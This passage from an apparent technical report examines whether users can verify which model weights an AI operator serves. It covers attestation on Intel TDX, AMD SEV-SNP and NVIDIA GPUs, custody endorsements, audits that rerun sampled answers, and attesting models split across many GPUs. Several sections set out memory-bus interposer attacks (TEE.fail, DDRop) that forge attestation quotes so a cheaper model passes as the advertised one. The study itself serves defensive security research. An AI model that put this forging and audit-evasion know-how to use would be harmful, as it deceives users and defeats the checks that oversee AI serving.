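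The processor gets a new PCK with each security update, so a verifier that requires the latest update will eventually reject quotes made with a stolen key. But the updates don't change how the processor encrypts memory, so the operator can repeat the theft. Once the operator has the key, they can remove the interposer, and an inspector who opens the server afterward would find nothing unusual.

### Borrowing a GPU report

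Only measured software in the VM links the GPU's report to the CPU's, and a forged CPU report removes that safeguard. The TEE.fail researchers therefore didn't need a key from an NVIDIA chip, and they didn't extract one. Their attack doesn't touch the GPU's memory either.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a software kit originally from Phala for running applications in TDX VMs, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They say on the attack's website, which Goodin quotes, that they don't own a GPU. Two applications built on dstack (a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for language models) passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

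In the running example, the operator forwards the user's nonce to an H100 in confidential mode elsewhere, perhaps one rented for an hour. That GPU returns a genuine, fresh report. The forged TDX quote makes it appear that approved software checked the GPU and loaded 7c41 onto it, but the answers come from 21fa on unprotected hardware.

Binding the GPU's report to a particular VM would stop the operator from using a report from someone else's GPU. It wouldn't restore proof of the weights, because an operator with a genuine GPU and a forged quote could still lie about what the GPU was running.

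### Keys inside AMD virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP reports are harder to forge with an interposer that only reads memory traffic. The security processor on the chip generates them. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as the technologies that keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an attacker can reach them. TEE.fail didn't forge an attestation report on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

It did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. The processor was hiding the VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, and OpenSSL's signing code avoided memory accesses that depend on the key. Neither precaution protects against someone who reads memory bus traffic.

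A model server could sign its answers with the same kind of key that web servers use to identify themselves. An operator could start a VM that really runs 7c41, obtain a genuine AMD report for the VM's key, and then steal that key. A cheap machine holding the key could sign answers from 21fa, and the user would attribute them to the attested model. Binding the report to each connection's own secrets makes this attack harder, but it doesn't protect a separate key for signing answers.

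Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's AI system, which runs on AMD's technology, has additional protections that would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers. Meta didn't dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD TEE.

Chuang and colleagues found the same weakness in applications on Intel processors. They extracted a key from a Secret Network program running in SGX and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking Intel's signing software. Moving Intel's attestation keys out of main memory would therefore leave the applications' own keys exposed.

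### Forging a report without stealing a key

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that makes the memory module silently ignore selected writes, so the old content stays in place. When the processor later reads that content, its encryption engine detects no error. They compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

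Earlier active attacks, such as Battering RAM, relied on redirecting addresses, which DDR5's design makes impractical. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. The researchers say it is also the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data.

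To forge a report, the attacker starts a VM containing any software they like. By suppressing writes, they give this VM access to memory it should never reach, including the TDX module's record of the VM's launch measurement, MRTD. The attacker replaces this measurement with that of an approved VM. When the VM requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid report containing the false measurement.

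Someone who can forge MRTD can also falsify the other measurements. The verifier trusts the runtime measurement registers only because MRTD is supposed to identify firmware that starts the measurement chain correctly. Rogue firmware with a false MRTD could submit exactly the hashes of a normal startup, so the VM could report software e09b and weights 7c41 while loading 21fa.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity protection, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say it doesn't prevent this forgery. The mode stops one VM from tampering with memory encrypted under another VM's key, but in this forgery the attacker changes a record encrypted under their own VM's key.

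In the default mode, the attacker can also tamper with someone else's VM. The researchers corrupted a setting that controls debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt. They then read the VM's memory in plain text and restored the original data, without changing the VM's attestation status. An attacker could use this method to obtain prompts or the key a server uses to sign its answers.

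DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD processors, though the paper describes forged attestation only for TDX. No signing key leaves the processor, so Intel has no leaked key to revoke. It would have to revoke the whole machine, and only after someone had discovered the attack. The interposer has to be in the server when the attacker forges a measurement, so a surprise inspection is more likely to find it than after a TEE.fail attack.

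### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. They say that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks.

- **Intel** said that TEE.fail doesn't change its position that attacks of this type are out of scope. A spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory's confidentiality and integrity, and preventing replay, would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. Intel didn't assign the attack a CVE.
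- **AMD**, in AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announced no mitigations, for the same reason. In a statement to Goodin, it said that SEV-SNP can help against attacks on memory after the server is off, but that its threat model excludes tapping the bus while a VM runs.
- **NVIDIA** said it was aware of the research and that physical controls, together with technologies such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

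Despite this exclusion, both CPU makers released fixes for BadRAM, and in 2026 AMD patched a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit. The makers seem more likely to fix flaws that an update can repair.

HD Moore, a security researcher who runs runZero, found it surprising that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point." Buyers could easily miss the exclusion because several companies' product descriptions suggested protection against people with access to the hardware. The chipmakers defend the exclusion by saying that large cloud companies guard their buildings well. The essay on permissionless TEEs accepts this and describes a Google data center with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Getting an interposer in and out would involve several people, any of whom might report it.

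Whether that is good enough depends on who might want to swap the model. If an operator rents its servers from a large cloud company, it can't open them, and the cloud company gains little from helping it serve a cheaper model. If the operator owns the servers, the exclusion covers the party the user wants to check. The user can't tell from an ordinary report which case applies, and Daniel Genkin, a coauthor of WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't check a server's location themselves.

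Blockchain networks changed their rules soon after the attacks. Many had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. WireTap recommended that networks require further permission, and Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and drew up a list of trusted ones. It has since let machines hosted on Microsoft Azure join without manual approval, because Azure's signature shows where they are. According to the essay, every network that published a response already had such controls or added them. Intel and Sakurai have proposed more general schemes in which an organization vouches for the processors it controls.

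### Repairing the encryption

Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine of existing processors through a microcode update, so these processors will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

Programmers can protect particular secrets in the meantime. TEE.fail suggests storing a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data. The processor encrypts 128 bits at a time, so each encrypted block includes a counter, and changing the counter keeps ciphertexts from repeating. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a signing key but not for a whole VM. The counter alone wouldn't stop DDRop, because an old block with an old counter still decrypts correctly.

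Server processors already have a limited check against redirected memory accesses. Intel's paper *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes a marker bit, stored in the space that server memory reserves for error correction, which shows whether the last write to a block came from SGX. A non-SGX read of an SGX block returns a fixed value. If SGX reads a block without the marker, it treats this as an attack and shuts down. But the bit doesn't show which SGX block was read or whether its content is current.

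A lasting fix needs new hardware. Academic proposals include *SecScale* (2024), a design for a server TEE that scales to large memories, and *SecDDR* (2022), which adds low-overhead protection to the connection between processor and memory, where all four attacks take place. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for chip makers to add such protection.

Recent product announcements don't contradict this. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD introduced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026, but they are in its Versal line, not the EPYC line that runs confidential VMs. In October, Intel said it would drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists the main additions as trusted connections to devices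 and quantum-resistant cryptography, neither of which would prevent an attacker from replaying old memory contents.

Dropping SGX could still affect attestation, because TDX currently uses an SGX enclave to sign its quotes. Intel will presumably need a new signer. If the new signer's key never leaves the chip, a TEE.fail attacker could no longer steal it from memory. DDRop's forgery would still work, because it falsifies the measurement before the processor signs it.

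## Can an operator who owns the hardware be checked?

A hospital that rents confidential VMs from a large cloud company fears a dishonest administrator or an intruder. The cloud company fears them too, because one proven attack on a customer would probably lose it more business than the data is worth. But an AI company that serves its own model from its own data center can save money by loading the quantized copy, 21fa, in place of 7c41, and it employs the guards who control access to the hardware.

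Chip makers designed attestation for the hospital's situation. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* distinguishes three roles: running the confidential VM, managing the host's software, and owning the server and its building. An ordinary cloud customer has a contract with whoever manages the host and owns the server, and can sue if something goes wrong. The user of an AI company's API has no such contract and may not even know who owns the servers.

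| Who runs the model | Who owns the servers | Can the party that gains from a swap open the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| A startup | a large cloud company | no |
| A reseller | a small hosting company | perhaps, if the host cooperates |
| An AI company | the same AI company | yes |
| A cloud company with its own model | the same cloud company | yes |

An ordinary attestation report doesn't distinguish these cases. Several groups have therefore proposed custody endorsements, which are signed statements of who physically controls a machine and where it is.

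### Linking a confidential VM to the server's TPM

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses the TPM, a security chip in the server that records the startup process and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the identity key of each TPM in its data centers, so a verifier can trace a TPM's signature to that company.

The difficulty is to show that the confidential VM runs on the same server as the TPM. An operator could run the VM on a machine in a basement and forward the TPM requests to a rented cloud server. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. On a server where the tenant installs the hypervisor, DCEA counters it as follows:

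1. The server starts with Intel TXT, a processor feature that measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM program into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential VM puts the hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives two signed statements, the TDX quote and the virtual TPM's list of measurements.
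5. The verifier follows one certificate chain to Intel and the other to the cloud company. It checks the nonce in both statements, the hash of the key, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

The TPM's certificate identifies the machine, since two servers with the same software produce the same measurements. The procedure also shows which hypervisor is running, so a verifier can reject a host modified for side-channel attacks such as TDXRay. If the cloud company manages the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, the procedure is shorter, but the link then depends more on the company's conduct than on hardware.

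Rezabek and colleagues timed each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to sign its measurements, and a physical one took about 0.55. Producing a TDX quote took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on the team's own server. Comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. The team puts the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, but with the physical TPM and the team's own server, the times add up to about 1.9 seconds. A user who checks once per session would hardly mind either delay.

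Few servers can run the full procedure. Of the five cloud companies the team surveyed, only Google fully supported both versions with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurement registers that the comparison needs.

The team also proved that an accepted pair of statements must come from one machine, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, and an operator who has extracted an Intel key from its own server can forge them. The operator could rent an honest cloud server, have the virtual TPM there sign the nonce, and write the hash of that TPM's key into a forged TDX quote. To catch this, a verifier would apparently also need to know which Intel processor shares a server with which TPM.

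### Signing the identity of the chip

A list of approved processors deals with the stolen key more directly, because Intel's certificate for the key still identifies the server the key came from.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) uses one of these identifiers, the platform instance identity (PIID), which a server generates when it first starts. The server's owner signs a statement that links the PIID to the owner's name for a fixed period. The verifier compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the quote's certificate.

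Intel doesn't sign platform ownership endorsements. Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) write in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is "only as trustworthy as" its signer, and they let relying parties decide which signers to accept. The signer can be someone other than the owner, such as a service that acts for the owner.

Their format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. They advise short validity periods, yet Intel's own tool sets five years by default. If a server leaves its data center in June 2027 with an endorsement that lasts until June 2031, that endorsement can stay valid for four more years. A factory reset prevents this by giving the server a new PIID, to which the old endorsement doesn't apply. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a colluding data center could remove an endorsed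 server without resetting it.

POE also gives no information about the hypervisor, which DCEA measures. For a user worried about substituted weights, this gap matters less than the stolen key, as long as the processor and its firmware keep the hypervisor out of the VM.

Intel has started to ship the tools. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a generator that extracts the identifiers from certificates and quotes. By September 2026, according to Sakurai, Intel's attestation software included POE. No large cloud company appears to have published such endorsements for its servers yet.

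Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, does much the same for chips from several makers. An organization sets up a certificate authority and signs the permanent identifier of each processor it manages, which both Intel and AMD processors have. It signs the identifier rather than the attestation keys because the keys change with every security update. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on a TDX machine, roughly a third as long as the ordinary verification. If a server is sold or broken into, the organization can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

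AMD has a narrower arrangement for cloud companies, in which a registered company can have its servers sign their reports with a key that AMD has certified for that company. The report then shows whose cloud it came from. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation allows other organizations to use the arrangement.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google sign

Google has changed the most in 2026. Earlier in the year, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that Google did not sign a custody statement for its TDX machines, so nothing in an attestation report distinguished them from a home server with the same firmware. Google has since added what it calls a provenance check.

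Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks on where a quote came from. In the first, a program takes the processor's identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up in a public registry. If the server belongs to Google, the registry returns its location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. A home server fails this lookup. The second check identifies the particular VM. Google hashes the customer's project number, the location and the VM's number together and puts the result in the quote's MR_OWNER field, so a quote from another customer's VM doesn't match. The sample program gets these numbers from a Google service it contacts from inside the VM, so a distant user would need another source for them.

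Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software. It prefers POE, which any hosting company can adopt, but chose Google's check because it is already available.

| Service | Evidence of custody | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon signs the whole attestation document | no encrypted memory, and Amazon vouches for both the software and the custody |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft certifies the key of the VM's virtual TPM | outsiders can't match the paravisor to its published source code |
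| Google, TDX machines | registry of processors, plus the VM's identity in the quote | outsiders can't inspect the firmware's source code |
| Google Confidential Space | Google signs a token about the workload | runs only containers, not whole VMs |

Microsoft also offers a service that checks the hardware's report and signs the result. *TEE engineering Part 1* describes the signature as a statement that the TEE is running legitimately in Microsoft's cloud. The service is convenient, but the user then relies on Microsoft's signed result instead of the chip's own report.

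All four arrangements help a user who suspects a startup that rents its servers. The startup can't physically open the servers, and the cloud company's statement shows that they are kept where the startup can't get to them.

### When the endorser is the suspect

None of this works against an AI company with its own data center. The company buys a server with PIID 3d71, truthfully signs an endorsement stating that it owns the server, and uses an interposer to extract the signing key. It then answers users by running weights 21fa on ordinary machines, and forges quotes that list software e09b and weights 7c41. The PIID in each quote matches the endorsement, so the user's program accepts the machine.

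DCEA has the same problem, because the company would be certifying its own TPMs. The designers don't claim to solve this. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines. An AI company also has a reputation to lose, but it would save money on every answer from a substituted model, and few outsiders could detect the substitution.

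A cloud company that runs its own model is in no better position. Google's registry can show that a server belongs to Google, but that doesn't help someone who suspects Google of serving a different Gemini model than it claims.

An endorsement still has some value when the company being checked signs it. It stops a third party from passing off its own machine as the company's. It also commits the company to a list of processors, so an inspector can ask to see processor 3d71, and a verifier can compare the length of the list with the number of processors that sign quotes. But to be evidence against the company, an endorsement has to come from someone who is independent of the company and has some way of knowing what happens to the server.

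### Hosting by someone else

The simplest remedy is for the AI company to rent servers from a host that gains nothing from the swap. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Google and Apple had built a platform on Google Cloud for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple's customers. Apple is responsible for the service there, but Google holds the hardware. In Apple's own data centers, Apple controls how the servers are made, set up and run, and Flashbots notes that this leaves no room for independent verification.

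Outside hosting works only if the host is independent of the AI company. A cloud company that owns part of the AI company, or takes a share of its revenue, would also profit from answers that are cheaper to produce. A host can also use the physical attacks against the AI company, with an interposer that steals secret weights or the keys that protect them, so the AI company may refuse to place its best model on someone else's servers. Large developers with their own data centers would also have to move at least some of their traffic to an outside host.

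### Witnesses and seals

The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to look at the servers. It shares its name with Rezabek and colleagues' paper, but it is a group of companies that maintains a registry linking processor identifiers to physical locations. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes three levels:

- **Level 1:** Members verify in person that a provider controls a particular server.
- **Level 2:** The server's TPM supplies evidence as in DCEA.
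- **Level 3:** Monitoring continues after the first check.

Only the first level was operating when the essay appeared. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the registry as shared and public. According to the essay, however, outsiders couldn't yet query it, and members have to verify every processor separately, which doesn't scale to many servers.

Accounts of the approval rule differ. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes a group whose members must all approve a machine, while Sakurai mentions a majority vote. Many members sell or use TEE services, so they benefit if buyers trust such machines. They also compete with one another, which may make collusion harder. A relying party still has reason to ask who the witnesses were and who paid them.

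A visit establishes only what the witness saw that day. An operator could have extracted a key a week earlier and removed the interposer, or could install one after the witness leaves. Seals and a factory reset could help with both. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could vouch for servers on a company's own premises by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. They don't build or test such a system. A procedure that combines the existing proposals might look like this:

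1. An inspector opens the server and finds no interposer.
2. The operator performs a factory reset while the inspector watches, and the server's PIID changes from 3d71 to a8f0. Quotes made with a key stolen earlier still lead to 3d71.
3. The inspector puts the server in a sealed enclosure.
4. The inspector, not the operator, signs an endorsement for a8f0 that lasts a few months.
5. Inspectors return without notice and withdraw the endorsement if a seal is broken.

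Random visits can cover a large site with fairly little effort if operators can't repair broken seals. If an operator has opened 5 percent of its servers, an inspection of 50 random servers has about an 8 percent chance (0.95^50) of missing all the opened ones. Maintenance takes more effort. A site with 10,000 servers that opens 1 percent of them for repairs each month would need 100 supervised repairs a month and a new seal after each.

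The seal also has to withstand an operator with plenty of time and its own workshop. Sensors can raise an alarm before the next inspection visit, but the alarm must go to someone other than the operator, and the operator must not be able to silence the sensor.

### Rerunning answers on another machine

An auditor can check an AI company without relying on the company's hardware. The company signs the answers it delivers with an ordinary company key, so it can't later deny them. The auditor then picks some answers at random and reruns their prompts on a machine that the auditor or a neutral party holds, using weights that hash to 7c41.

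The two texts usually won't be identical even if the company is honest, as Cai and colleagues' tests showed. The auditor can instead score how likely 7c41 was to write the company's answer, as *API-TAIL* does. If a fraction f of the answers comes from another model, and the test recognizes such an answer with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in n samples is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f·d)^n

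If 2 percent of answers are substituted and the test recognizes half of those, an auditor who samples 500 answers has a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent, chance of detecting at least one substitution. This formula ignores false alarms. If the test also flags some honest answers, the auditor has to show that the company's answers are flagged more often than honest ones would be, which takes more samples.

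The operator must not learn which answers the auditor will check until it has delivered them, or it could use the right model only for those. The sample also has to come from real traffic or from test prompts that look like real traffic, because an operator that recognizes the auditor's account could use the right model only for that account.

For an open model, the auditor downloads the weights. A company with secret weights would have to send them to a machine it doesn't control. It could demand a confidential VM there, but whoever hosts the auditor's machine would have physical access to it, which could defeat the VM's protection.

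### Why more operators help one guarantee and hurt the other

The same conflict arises whenever several operators run one model, since one honest operator can be enough to expose a swap, but one dishonest operator is enough to leak a secret. If each operator is honest with probability 90 percent, independently of the others, the two chances move in opposite directions:

| Operators | At least one is honest: 1 − 0.1^N | All keep the secret: 0.9^N |
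|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% |

Real operators aren't fully independent. Five companies that use the same processors are exposed to the same hardware flaws, and several of them might have the same owner. Using operators in different countries makes it harder for one government to falsify every result. But according to the essay on permissionless TEEs, if each operator holds all the data, a government can get everything by compelling just one of them.

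Multiparty computation could ease the conflict. It splits the data so that no single operator can read it, and the operators calculate the result together. According to the essay, this takes time and network traffic, and a large language model would need a great deal of both.

An auditor who checks an open model with test prompts avoids most of the problem, because neither the weights nor the prompts are secret.

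## How is a model spread over many GPUs attested, and how much speed does it cost?

The examples so far put the whole model on one GPU, but large models don't fit. The weights of Kimi K2 take up 554 GB and an NVIDIA B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the model needs at least four of these GPUs. Operators split models in several ways, which they often combine:

- Tensor parallelism cuts the weight matrices of every layer into slices. Each GPU works on every token, and the GPUs combine their results in each layer.
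- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU some of the layers, and the data for a token passes from one GPU to the next.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Each GPU holds some of the experts.
- Data parallelism gives several GPUs the same weights and divides the users' requests among them.

To know which model is answering, a user needs evidence about everything that contributes to a token. Every CPU, GPU and switch must be genuine and run approved firmware, each GPU must hold the right share of the weights, and the group must not include any unmeasured device. With tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, valid reports from seven prove little, because the eighth can affect every token.

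### Hopper gives one tenant the whole server

GPUs in a large NVIDIA server exchange data over NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe, and NVSwitch chips route this traffic. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single confidential VM. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this mode encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not data on NVLink. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

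The NVLink traffic is therefore safe from other customers only because none of them can use the same switches. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the verifier checks that every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode, every switch is configured correctly, all devices have valid measurements, and their arrangement matches the expected one. This last check should reveal an extra or missing device. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the switches, among the software to install alongside the verifier, so it appears to run in the tenant's own VM, where the CPU report can cover it.

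Someone with physical access could still tap NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this but adds that attackers may struggle to get equipment that decodes the proprietary NVLink technology. This difficulty may not last, since tapping a memory bus also used to be expensive.

### Blackwell divides the switches among tenants

With Protected PCIe, a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight. Blackwell server GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, so several confidential VMs can share the switches. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link.

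Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this for Phala on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Fabric Manager offered 15 fixed partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. A model that needs three GPUs therefore gets four. The team had the server for a limited time and couldn't test every size fully.

| GPUs in the VM | What the team confirmed |
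|---|---|
| 2 | The GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second. Two such VMs ran side by side, and each had access only to its own GPUs. |
| 4 | Two such VMs started side by side, GPU attestation passed in both, and the NVLink connections were healthy. The team ran no computations. |
| 8 | A bug in the host's software prevented the test. |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports results from a model run on eight B200s, which also shows that eight GPUs can work together in confidential mode.

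Sharing the switches weakens attestation because Fabric Manager now runs on the host. Yin and Wang's tenant could check the TDX quote, the GPU reports, the GPUs' mode and ready state, and the NVLink connections visible from the VM. But it couldn't tie the Fabric Manager program or its settings to this evidence, or verify the switches' routing tables, which determine where its NVLink traffic can go. The host could therefore change Fabric Manager and the routing tables without affecting any report the tenant receives.

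It isn't clear how much this helps an operator who wants to substitute a model. If only the right GPUs have the encryption keys, another device shouldn't be able to read or alter traffic that the host misdirects. Yin and Wang didn't demonstrate an attack. They suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested VM and signing the routing tables. Until then, they want cloud platforms to disclose that confidential VMs with several B300 GPUs depend on the host's control software.

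### Vera Rubin extends protection to a rack

NVIDIA describes the whole Vera Rubin rack, the NVL72, as a "unified security domain". According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, this is possible because NVIDIA's Vera CPU has confidential computing features. The user would then presumably rely on NVIDIA alone for both the CPU and GPU attestation reports.

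NVIDIA said in July 2026 that the racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. In October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave offers them in its cloud. NVIDIA's account of CoreWeave's first benchmark gives only speed per megawatt and doesn't mention confidential mode. No one outside NVIDIA seems to have published a test of its claims about the rack's encryption or attestation.

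Some of the components needed for rack-wide attestation exist. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes signed measurements from the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards, along with reference values to check them against. A verifier could use these to check a switch's firmware. But approved firmware can still follow a bad routing table, so the evidence would also have to cover the routes. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, in the abstract of a talk that was to present NVIDIA's solution for multiple servers.

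In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA's documentation says that the server's owner is outside the trust boundary but that the tenant's own administrators and host software "remain trusted." This helps a developer keep its weights secret from a cloud company, but it is less useful to a user who distrusts the developer.

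### Data between servers

Large services usually need more than one server. A network card normally copies data directly from one server's GPU memory to another's, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, then to the other GPU. The encrypted link between a CPU and a GPU carries only about 10 GB per second.

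This detour particularly affects services that read prompts on some machines and write answers on others. Some operators split the work because reading a prompt, called prefill, needs a lot of calculation, while writing the answer one token at a time, called decode, depends more on memory speed. The prefill machine has to send its intermediate results, the KV cache, to the decode machine. In one of Yin and Wang's single-server tests, each request used 1.1 GiB of cache. At 10 GB per second, the two encrypted transfers of that cache between CPU and GPU would take about 0.24 seconds in total, not counting the network. Neither team measured a service split across machines like this.

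Attestation has to cover both the prefill and decode machines. A prefill machine running the quantized copy, 21fa, can produce a cache of the same shape as the advertised model, 7c41, would. The decode machine would probably accept it, and the answer would come partly from each copy. So the decode machine's measured software has to verify the prefill machine's attestation before accepting a cache from it.

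TDISP could restore direct copying by admitting both the GPU and the network card to the confidential VM, but this would add the network card and its firmware to the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's DOCA networking software also offers encryption, at up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

### One hash for two servers

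Suppose the advertised model takes up 560 GB, and an operator splits it over two servers with four GPUs each. Server A holds layers 1 to 40 and server B holds layers 41 to 80. Within each server, tensor parallelism divides every layer among the four GPUs, so each GPU has about 70 GB. Measured software could combine the shares into a hash tree:

share hash = H(server ‖ GPU position ‖ weights on this GPU)

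server hash = H(share 1 ‖ share 2 ‖ share 3 ‖ share 4)

group hash = H(hash of server A ‖ hash of server B)

| Server | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 | Server hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3e07 | b81c | 09d4 | f265 | 6a90 |
| B | 77ca | 10ee | c5b3 | 8d12 | d31f |

Hashing the two server hashes, 6a90 and d31f, together gives the group hash, 52be. If GPU 3 in server B receives a quantized share, its share hash, the hash of server B and the group hash all change. A verifier can find the GPU with the wrong share by comparing the two server hashes, then the four share hashes, with their expected values. The positions serve the same purpose as the block numbers in Sentry.

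The reference value 52be depends on how the operator splits the model. Splitting the same weights over eight GPUs in one server would produce a different group hash, so whoever publishes the reference value has to publish the layout too. It is simpler to give both servers the same dm-verity disk, with the root hash of the whole model in each CPU report, and have measured software divide the weights. This needs no new reference value for the weights, but the verifier has to trust that software. Separate share hashes are more useful for rechecking the weights in GPU memory.

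The right group hash still doesn't show that server A is working with server B. An operator could attest both and then have A send its intermediate results to a third server, which holds layers 41 to 80 of 21fa. To prevent this, A's measured software has to attest B, accept only the hash d31f, and bind B's report to the connection between them. B has to check A in the same way. Each server could also put in its report data the hash of a membership list containing every member's public key and server hash. The user could then check that the lists match to confirm that the reports belong to the same group.

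### When one report fails

A failed report should disqualify every machine that works on the same tokens. In the example, a bad GPU in server B makes the whole group unreliable, because every token passes through B. If the operator runs a second copy of the model on two other servers, that copy can keep running. A failed prefill machine affects every decode machine that has used its caches, so the service should delete those caches and process the prompts again.

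This rule makes large groups fragile. If a proportion p of reports fails for harmless reasons, such as the Hopper memory repair described earlier, the chance that a group of N devices fails is

P(group fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each device has a 0.1 percent chance of failing attestation, the chance that at least one fails is 0.8 percent for eight GPUs and 10 percent for the 108 CPUs and GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, assuming independent failures. When one device fails, it is safer to replace it, load its share of the weights again and attest the new group than to accept 107 valid reports out of 108, because the remaining device could hold the wrong weights.

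How long this takes depends heavily on the loading software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader, but 8.4 seconds at best with their own, which runs several encrypted transfers in parallel. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold "slowdown" in the paper's abstract is the difference between the loaders, not the effect of confidential mode. Fast loading also helps a dishonest operator, who could swap models between periodic checks in seconds instead of the two minutes assumed earlier.

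### Why confidential inference is slower

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, had already reported that most GPU programs on the H100 ran about as fast as usual once started, but that starting them and copying data took longer. The same is true of Blackwell. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed, but encrypted staging buffers cut the transfer rate from CPU to GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second.

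Generating a token takes many small GPU programs, and the CPU has to start each one through an encrypted command channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that one start takes 15.7 microseconds on a B200 in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. This gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of program starts × 12 microseconds

For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on vLLM, 185 program starts per step should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which reduced throughput by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a series of program starts and submits them together. In a synthetic test with 181 starts, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph but only 1.04 times as long with one.

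Confidential mode also prevents the server from copying a finished token to the CPU while the GPU begins the next one, as it normally does. The program that requests the copy has to wait for it to finish, and the GPU may sit idle. According to Yin and Wang, vLLM's default scheduling, which overlaps this work, normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 milliseconds in confidential mode.

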